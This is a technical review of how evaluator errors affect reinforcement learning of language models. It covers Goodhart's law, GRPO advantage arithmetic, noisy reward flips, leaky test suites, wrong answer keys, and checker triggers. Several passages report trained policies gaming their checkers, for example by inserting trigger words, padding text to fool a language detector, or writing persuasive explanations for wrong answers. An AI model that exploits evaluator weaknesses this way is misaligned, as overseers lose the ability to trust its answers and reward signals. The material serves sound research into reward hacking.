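# Evaluator noise and evaluator errors that a trained policy can induce

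## Two kinds of evaluator error and four forms of Goodhart's law

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, by having an evaluator score their outputs and making outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. Some evaluator errors would happen whatever the system wrote, such as when a tired annotator presses the wrong button. Others happen because of how the system wrote, including its tone, its argument, and the evidence it included or left out. The difference matters because a system can learn to cause only the second kind, by writing in ways that mislead its evaluator. Goodhart's law describes the wider problem, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it.

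An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) included the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The correct answer is no, because the share is about 48 percent. An evaluator might reject the wrong answer, "Yes", when it appears alone, but later accept it when it comes with a confident paragraph about Brazil's size and enormous cities. If the evaluator would still have rejected "Yes" on its own, the paragraph caused the mistake.

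### How a verdict becomes a reward

A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for each prompt. An evaluator is the person, program, or other language model that scores those outputs. An output's true reward is the score it deserves, and its proxy reward is the score the evaluator gives it. Training uses only the proxy reward. A false positive occurs when the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative occurs when it rejects a right one.

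In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs or pick the better of two, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts the policy toward those that scored well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the reward model is only a proxy for human preference. A policy that optimizes too hard against it may produce outputs that score highly but that people do not prefer. The policy's outputs also change during training, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

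A language model can judge answers in place of people. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a set-up in which one model both writes the candidate answers and judges them. As judge, the model gets a question and a candidate answer, with no reference answer, and returns a score that a cut-off turns into "accept" or "reject". Training pairs accepted outputs with rejected ones and makes the accepted output in each pair more likely.

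Automatic checkers serve where somebody can write down in advance what a right answer looks like. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual loop. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses. The checker compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program against tests, and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then rates every response against its own group (a small constant that prevents division by zero is left out here):

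A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the checker accepts two responses out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage A of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If one of the two accepted responses is wrong, it still gets +1.7. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

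### Exogenous and induced errors

An evaluator's error is exogenous if its probability, given whether the answer is right, does not depend on anything the policy can vary. A software fault that flips one verdict in twenty produces exogenous errors, as does an annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong box.

An induced error is an evaluator mistake caused by how the policy presented, framed or selected what the evaluator saw. "Presentation" here means everything in an output except the answer itself, including tone, length, argument, layout and choice of evidence. A trigger is a feature of the output that the policy can produce and that raises the chance of a wrong approval. Triggers need not resemble arguments. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

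The definition does not require an intention to deceive, and on the evidence so far, intention makes little difference to the evaluator. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges on wrong answers with and without an explanation. The judges' rejection rate fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points when the answer came with an ordinary plausible justification, 13.8 points when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 12.5 points when it came with text written to persuade. A policy that merely explains its wrong answers, as chatbots habitually do, therefore gets about the same benefit as one that tries to persuade the judge.

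### Measuring the effect of presentation

The two showings of the Brazil answer suggest a way to measure induced error. Take a question x and a wrong answer a, and hold both fixed. Choose a plain presentation p0 as the baseline, then change the presentation to p and nothing else. The induced effect is the change in the probability that the evaluator accepts:

Δ(p, p0) = P(accept | x, a, p) − P(accept | x, a, p0)

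If an evaluator accepts a wrong answer 20 percent of the time when it is stated alone and 55 percent of the time when it comes with an argument, the argument's effect is 35 percentage points. Subtracting the 20 percent excludes the mistakes the evaluator would have made anyway.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) formalize the same idea for reward models in *RATE*. They ask how much the reward would change, on average, if one attribute of a response switched from absent to present and everything else stayed the same. Comparing the average reward of responses that have the attribute with that of responses that lack it gives a misleading estimate when attributes are correlated. If the gloomy responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference in average reward includes the effect of typos as well as any effect of gloom.

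Holding everything else fixed is hard in practice. For example, a language model that rewrites a gloomy text as a cheerful one tends to correct typos too. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites, since both have had their typos corrected. The unintended changes cancel out on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward is additive. Adding an attribute to texts that lack it can also have a quite different effect from removing it from texts that have it.

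Experiments on human evaluators have the same problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to respond either cautiously or assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. Because the instruction might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with these checks, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to the ideal because it takes an answer that a model has already given and adds only a marker of confidence or doubt, such as "I am confident that", so judges see the same answer in confident, neutral and hedged versions.

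The size of Δ depends on the baseline, and there is no neutral way to pick one. The Brazil question comes from an experiment with 308 people, who answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. Its answers came bare, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Counting agreement with the system as acceptance, the raw averages were these:

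| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

An explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points compared with the bare answer, and by 14.6 points compared with an answer with sources. With both an explanation and sources, acceptance was 1.3 points below that of the bare answer, so someone using the bare answer as p0 could report that explanation plus sources induces no error. Sources probably lower acceptance because some people open them. When the system was wrong, participants who clicked a link got the question right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but did not click.

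Even a bare answer may be the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough* also gave its judges vacuous explanations, which used the same prompt format but contained no support for the answer. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, the judge accepted 36 to 39 percent when given a plausible explanation and 10 percent when given a vacuous one. That 10 percent reflects some mixture of the changed format, the reshuffled answer options and the judge's inconsistency, leaving roughly 26 to 29 points for the content of the explanation.

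When people are the evaluators, the choice of baseline determines whether merely naming an answer counts as persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant argue against the correct answer that each participant had been most confident in. Some participants saw one line of text stating that a wrong answer was correct, and 17 percent of them adopted it. Others talked with the assistant for up to five minutes, and 42 percent of them adopted the wrong answer. If p0 is the rate after the one-line message, the effect is 25 points. If p0 is the rate with no message, the effect would also include most or all of the 17 points, which did not come from argument. Because the two groups were separate, the 25 points are an average over people and cannot show which individuals the conversation changed.

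An older result has this problem too, and no calculation can correct it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with the help of a wrong ChatGPT explanation were right 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people with no help and 54 percent for people with retrieved passages on the same claims. Neither the 14-point nor the 19-point difference isolates the effect of presentation, because the explanation also included ChatGPT's wrong verdict, which the other two groups never saw.

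As the right-hand column of the table shows, explanations also raised acceptance of right answers, an effect that Δ leaves out. The increase was 11.0 points, compared with 4.6 for wrong answers. An evaluator's discrimination is defined here as the acceptance rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones. It was −11.0 points for bare answers (the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong) and −4.6 with explanations. So people accepted more wrong answers but also became slightly better at separating right from wrong. The change was mainly in their acceptance threshold, meaning how much apparent merit they wanted to see before agreeing. A positive Δ on wrong answers can come from an evaluator becoming more lenient or more confused, and finding out which requires data on right answers as well.

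### Random or systematic is another question

Research on automatic checkers usually sorts errors differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) calls an error systematic when the checker consistently gives the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property, and contrasts this with random noise. A random error is independent of both the question and the output, given whether the answer is right. Every random error is therefore exogenous, though an exogenous error need not be random.

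If the right answer to a maths problem is 15 but the answer key says 12, the error is systematic, because it recurs every time the problem comes up. Every response that reaches 15 loses its reward however the policy words it, and no wording could have caused the error in the key. The policy does control which number it gives, and a response of 12 is rewarded, so a policy that meets the problem often enough could memorize the 12. But that teaches it nothing it can use on a problem with a correct key, and presentation plays no part in it. Such errors are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11 percent of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

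A checker that passes any output containing a particular word also errs systematically, but the policy can cause this error by including the word. An audit that records only "systematic" would not distinguish this case from the previous one, in which the policy cannot cause the error.

An error can be unpredictable without being exogenous. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the conversations persuaded 42 percent of people, and nobody could have predicted exactly who would be persuaded. In a log of verdicts, these errors might look like noise, but they were induced, because changing the presentation made them more likely.

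### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant argued in a 2017 post that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them further. In the paper's setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so the regulator keeps the options on which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks the statistical link between M and G. The mechanisms often occur together.

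**Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's error. In the simplest model M = G + noise, so an option with a very high M probably has a high G and lucky noise as well. If goal and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ_G² and σ², the expected goal value of an option that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²)

When true quality and measurement error have equal variances, on average half of a high score's margin above the mean is luck. The top scorer in one exam will usually do less well in the next. That student may still be the best choice, but is not as good as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable wherever the metric is inexact.

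In the **extremal** form, pushing the metric to extreme values leads into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so a rule for estimating storm damage from its readings can work in ordinary weather but fail in a hurricane. Sometimes the rule is too simple to hold outside the observed range, and sometimes the world works differently at the extremes.

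In **causal** Goodhart, the regulator intervenes instead of selecting, and the intervention breaks the link between M and G. Marks correlate with learning, so a teacher who wants pupils to learn might try to raise their marks, and the quickest way is to write in higher ones. That raises M but not G. Selecting pupils who already had high marks would have preserved the link.

In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. The standard example, possibly a legend, is set in colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to kill and hand in. This form can occur even without an incentive, because an agent that knows which metric the regulator will use can arrange in advance for the options that score well on it to serve the agent's goals too. The classification can depend on whether the regulator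 or another agent acts. A teacher who inflates marks while pursuing their own goal for the class is an example of the causal form, but if a school authority pays teachers by their pupils' marks, the same inflation is adversarial.

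## Errors the policy cannot bring about: random reward flips and leaky tests

The regressional form of Goodhart's law can occur even when nobody games the metric, as long as the metric includes some random error. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a question and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Each score U is the sum of the answer's true value V and an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

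The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.5. With equal variances, V and X contribute equally to it on average, so the winning answer gains about 1.25 in true value and the rest is error. A perfect evaluator would have gained 1.77 from the same 16 answers, and the noisy one needs about 100 answers to match that. Noise makes selection less efficient, but choosing from more answers still gives better results on average. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the best of 16 still gains 0.56 in true value, though it gains 5.6 in score.

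Real reward models fit this picture loosely. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each, and treated each model in turn as the true reward for the others. If rewards and noise were both normally distributed, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs should predict the quality of a policy optimized against it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. One likely reason is that a trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the mistakes it learned from the random label flips are tied to particular texts.

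### Errors with heavy tails

The even split between value and luck depends on the normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that some independent errors cancel the benefit of selection. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. Suppose the error X is heavy-tailed, the true value V has a much lighter tail, and we keep only answers that score above a threshold t. As t rises, the average true value of the selected answers approaches the average for all answers, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error, which is independent of V. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers grows without bound as t rises.

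Developers usually penalize a policy for moving away from the model it started as, and measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Kwa and colleagues show that, even with this penalty, a policy can gain reward while its outputs get no better and it remains almost indistinguishable from the original model. Suppose the original model produces outputs with reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the policy produces them with probability 10/t. With t = 1,000, the policy produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, which raises its average reward by more than 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gains as much at a divergence of about 0.0003.

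That construction works only if an output gets the same error every time the evaluator scores it. If the evaluator drew a new error each time, an output with one huge score would get an ordinary one the next time, and the policy would gain nothing by repeating it. Independence in the proof means only that the size of an error gives no information about the true value, so a policy may still be able to find the outputs with large errors.

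Averaging no longer removes noise that changes at every scoring if the noise is heavy-tailed. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added Cauchy noise, which has no mean, to the rewards in maths training. A single extreme reward can then dominate its group's mean and standard deviation. On one set of competition problems, a small Qwen model reached 22.5 percent with GRPO and 32.5 percent with a method built to resist outliers, although that method also changed another part of the training.

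To see whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores were mostly roughly normal, though one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A bounded reward avoids the problem of heavy tails. But even with light tails, selecting for high reward can fail if the error is related to the true value, V. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 for answers with V between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error is zero on average at every level of quality. Yet as the selection threshold rises, nearly all the selected answers are mediocre ones with V between −1 and 1, because error can raise only their scores.

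### Random errors in right-or-wrong verdicts

When the reward is 1 or 0, no error can be extreme, and two numbers describe a randomly erring evaluator: its rate of false positives among wrong answers (FPR) and its rate of false negatives among right ones (FNR). Write r = 1 for a right answer and r = 0 for a wrong one. On average a wrong answer earns FPR and a right answer earns 1 − FNR. A single formula covers both:

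E[observed reward | r] = FPR + J · r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, equals the acceptance rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, so it is the evaluator's discrimination.

If a share q of the answers in a GRPO group are right, the group's observed mean reward is on average FPR + J · q. GRPO subtracts this mean from each answer's reward, which leaves J · (r − q) on average. The FPR cancels because it adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward. A perfect evaluator would give r − q, so the errors multiply the signal by J. If an evaluator has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, and half the answers in a group are right, then right answers earn 0.7 on average, wrong ones earn 0.2, and the group mean is 0.45. Right answers are therefore 0.25 above the mean, compared with 0.5 under a perfect evaluator. Individual rewards vary widely around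 these averages, but the variation averages out over many groups and the 0.25 advantage remains. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which rescales the signal again.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this signal through training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest version of their model,

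dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0. At J = 0 there is no systematic change, and below zero p rises towards 1. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning but does not change where it ends, and Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps required. Progress also nearly stops when p is close to 1, because a policy that never answers correctly gives the evaluator nothing to reinforce.

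They tested the model on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. Accuracy after two passes through about 10,000 problems, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
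|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, and the change just below zero is large. Rad and colleagues suspect that J was effectively below −0.1 in the last run, because their software scored over-long responses as failures and a deteriorating model may write more of them.

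At J = 0.3, the run with only false positives scored 1.4 points lower than the run with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their results on how fast errors disappear late in training, but by those results, the run with only false positives should have done better. The division by σ is a more plausible explanation. Early in training, about 87 percent of the answers were wrong, so a high false positive rate made the rewards vary much more (σ was about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for false negatives only). Dividing by a larger σ weakens the signal.

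The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

### How much random error training survives

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards on randomly chosen questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it initially scored about 5 percent. Its score peaked at 75.85 percent with correct rewards and still reached 72.02 percent with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions. Training collapsed at a flip rate of 50 percent, where J is 0 and the verdicts carry no information.

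On a flipped question, the update pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. But accuracy levelled off within 150 steps of 128 problems each, less than one pass through the data, so the policy probably never saw the same flipped question twice and had no chance to memorize a wrong answer. General reasoning skill did carry over between questions, and 60 percent of the questions rewarded it.

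A second experiment by Lv and colleagues weakens the result as evidence of learning from noisy verdicts. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", and ignored its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise from 5 percent evidently came from abilities the model already had, which almost any encouragement of orderly working could draw out.

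A model without those abilities tolerates much less noise. When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, flipping the rewards on 30 percent of questions reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 to zero. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar pattern across tasks. Uninformative rewards still improved performance where the base model was already strong, but did not help Llama on maths, or either Qwen or Llama on difficult logic puzzles.

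It also matters whether errors flip individual verdicts or all the verdicts on a question. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected individual flips only to slow training. In programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, however, individual flips did more harm. Flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups kept performance within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group whose answers are all right or all wrong normally produces no update. Flipping the whole group keeps its rewards equal, but flipping a single verdict makes one answer look much better or worse than seven others that are equally right or wrong.

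Slower learning also lowers accuracy when training has a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their runs made a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty but without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so noise was not the only cause of the drop. With a KL penalty, slower learning also leads to a worse final policy. In the model that Rad and colleagues use, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A smaller J weakens the push, so the policy stops closer to where it began, however long training lasts.

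### Leaky test suites

A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program at every attempt. Such errors are systematic, so repetition does not average them out as it does random flips, which fall on different answers each time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how these errors affect training, with its main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance.

The study trained two sets of policies from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the same 250 short Python tasks. One set earned its rewards from the tasks' original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass an extended suite of about 105 tests per task. Five runs of 400 steps in each condition gave these results:

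- The policies trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more training reward.
- On 292 new tasks, scored with extended tests, they were 0.20 points worse. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

The extra reward therefore inflated the measurement without detectably changing ability. The bounds for two other small models fell within the same margin. But training on either suite improved performance on new tasks by less than 3 points, so the test had limited room to detect harm.

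To see whether the policy learned to write incorrect programs that pass the original tests, Zhang tracked the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended suite. This share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, with no clear trend. False passes made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on tasks where an inspection of 16 samples per task before training had found gaps in the tests, compared with 2.1 percent on other tasks. Untrained models already made mostly the same mistakes. In the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not converged on a single incorrect program.

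GRPO's comparison within groups explains part of this. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they get the same reward, so the signal doesn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so training reinforced only faulty code. False passes still did not become more common over 400 steps, or in a continuation of twice that length, though larger models and longer training might behave differently. The gaps in the tests also differ from task to task, so a faulty program that passes on one task gets no reward on another.

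On inspection, about 48 percent of the apparent false passes (uncertainty range 36 to 61 percent) were wrong programs that the original tests had missed. The rest failed the extended suite for other reasons, such as defective tests or time limits.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong answer key can do more damage, because it rejects every right answer as well as accepting a wrong one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset from earlier work that used supposedly incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key. Its creators had reported that training on it gave performance within 5 percent of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an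 equivalent form. A full screening removed 16.4 percent of the data.

They then trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points below a model trained on correct answers, and on two sets of competition problems it scored 8.5 to 10.0 points below. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from about 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent.

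The model learned the wrong answers easily because it had produced them itself. Average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers, and the model's outputs became less varied. The trained model still did slightly better than the untrained one on its first attempt, but it did up to 6.1 percent worse when given several attempts at each problem, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions it would try.

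J describes this kind of error poorly. A right answer never matches a wrong key, so J for that question is zero minus the chance that a wrong answer matches it. J is clearly negative if the key is the model's habitual mistake, but close to zero if the key is a random integer between 1 and 1,000, because matches are rare. Random keys were far more harmful in Zhu and Kang's experiments, although by J they should be less harmful. They left the model 6.7 to 27.8 percent below its untrained accuracy. This may be because a response ending in the model's usual mistake still contains orderly working, whereas one that matches a random number is more often a stray guess.

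*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most frequent wrong answer out of 96 attempts as the answer key, and again the result depended on the model. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost every key was wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the specific wrong answers. The Qwen finding is compatible with Zhu and Kang's, since a model can improve on its starting point and still do much worse than it would have with correct answers. Some of the keys labeled wrong may have been right, because an automatic checker had identified them.

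Human mistakes do similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. Across five base models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts rewards for known false positive and false negative rates, in effect undoing the multiplication by J. It did not consistently improve results on either the maths problems or the database queries. The correction assumes that errors are random, but a wrong answer key produces systematic ones.

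## Random errors and triggers compared in one experiment

The studies of random flips, leaky tests and wrong answer keys used different models, tasks and training settings, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of error type. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, compares error types in one experiment. The researchers trained the same models on the same task many times and changed only the checker's mistakes. Some mistakes were random, and others depended on a feature that the policy could include in its output or leave out.

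### An exact checker with deliberate faults

The task is to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each problem has three to six numbers, and the policy must reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A program can compute the right answer, so Egashira and colleagues could reward the policy with a faulty checker and measure its true accuracy with an exact one.

The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. The researchers set the difficulty of the problems so that both models started at roughly 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with the exact checker. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step. No problem appeared twice, so the policy could not memorize answers.

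The faults were of five kinds:

- The checker accepted 20 or 50 percent of wrong answers at random, or rejected 20 or 50 percent of right ones.
- It rejected right answers that contained a certain formatting code, a backslash and square bracket that open a displayed formula. In another version it rejected right answers that lacked the code.
- It rejected every response written in English.
- It accepted near misses, meaning answers within 10 percent or within 100 percent of the right one. For the problem above, where the answer is 79.637, the 10 percent version accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6.
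- It accepted any output that contained a chosen word, "Certainly" or "python". This imitates language-model judges that approve a response because of a single symbol or word.

After training, the researchers gave each model 500 new problems and sampled 16 responses to each. The average share of right answers was as follows:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
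| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
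| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

### Rejections that the policy learns to avoid

Random errors lowered Qwen's final accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, and Rad and colleagues likewise found that random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. This description fits OLMo less well. When half of its right answers were rejected, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the model trained with the exact checker. Training stopped at 500 steps, so it is unclear whether longer training would have closed the gap.

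Systematic rejections did no more damage than random ones. When the checker rejected right answers containing the formatting code, both models stopped using the code and finished within half a point of the models trained without errors. Rejecting right answers in English was a harsher test, because at the start this ruled out almost every right answer. Accuracy still rose after a long delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language-detection software by filling its responses with repeated English words.

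The way the policy presents its answers causes these rejections, so they are induced errors too. But an output that causes one loses its reward, so training makes such outputs rarer. This happens only if the policy can avoid the error. If a checker rejected every answer in a subject, the policy would get no reward there and would learn nothing from those questions.

### A plateau with "Certainly" and a collapse with "python"

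Training has the opposite effect on wrong approvals that the policy can cause. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy began its responses with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step". It still worked through the sum in the usual way and, on the example problem, reached the right answer, 79.637. Once nearly every response contained the word, the checker accepted nearly all of them. Most groups then had equal rewards, so the policy could learn almost nothing more from training, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent for Qwen and 54.3 percent for OLMo.

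Accepting near misses led to a similar plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, because the policy had learned to come close. Accepting answers within 100 percent of the correct value, instead of 10 percent, lowered performance by only another 2 to 4 points, presumably because the narrower range was already easy to hit.

When the chosen word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the models switched to the kind of response in which the chosen word normally occurs, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. For "python", that response is most likely a program, which leaves no number in the box because nobody runs it.

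This can train the policy to stop doing arithmetic. Suppose two of four responses contain "python" and no answer, while the other two attempt the sum and one gets it right. The faulty checker accepts both "python" responses and the correct answer. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of +0.58 and the failed attempt has −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for the "python" responses and −0.58 for the attempts at the sum, so training favors writing "python" over attempting the sum, even though the correct attempt earned full reward.

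The difference between the plateau and the collapse is even clearer when a model gets 16 tries at each problem. Qwen trained with the "Certainly" fault found the right answer at least once on 90.0 percent of problems, compared with 91.0 percent after training with the exact checker. It could still solve almost as many problems, but less reliably. After training with the "python" fault, it solved only 4.0 percent, down from 86.2 percent before training.

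### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To find out what makes one trigger worse than another, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. It measures whether outputs containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than average according to the exact checker:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage output y would get from the exact checker. In a group of four outputs, one of them right, the right output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong output has an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger occurs in the right output and one wrong output, its conditional advantage in that group is about +0.58.

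The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for sequences of three words or word fragments that could serve as triggers. They then carried out 51 training runs, each with a different trigger: 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. These four illustrate the outcomes:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy wrote |
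|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Correct working that used the phrase for each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Correct working that included the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct working without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | The instructions from the prompt, over and over, with no answer |

Frequent triggers tended to cause collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rarer triggers still spread if they appeared alongside correct answers, but died out if they appeared alongside wrong ones.

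Frequency matters partly because the policy must produce a trigger before the checker can reward it. If responses to a problem were independent, a phrase found in 5.9 percent of them would be missing from 78 percent of groups of four. In those groups, only right answers earn reward, and right answers rarely contain "let me verify". At 12.8 percent, the phrase would be missing from 58 percent of groups. That difference is not huge, and the two negative triggers also have different effects, since a model can still finish the problem after checking its work but never starts it if it copies out the prompt.

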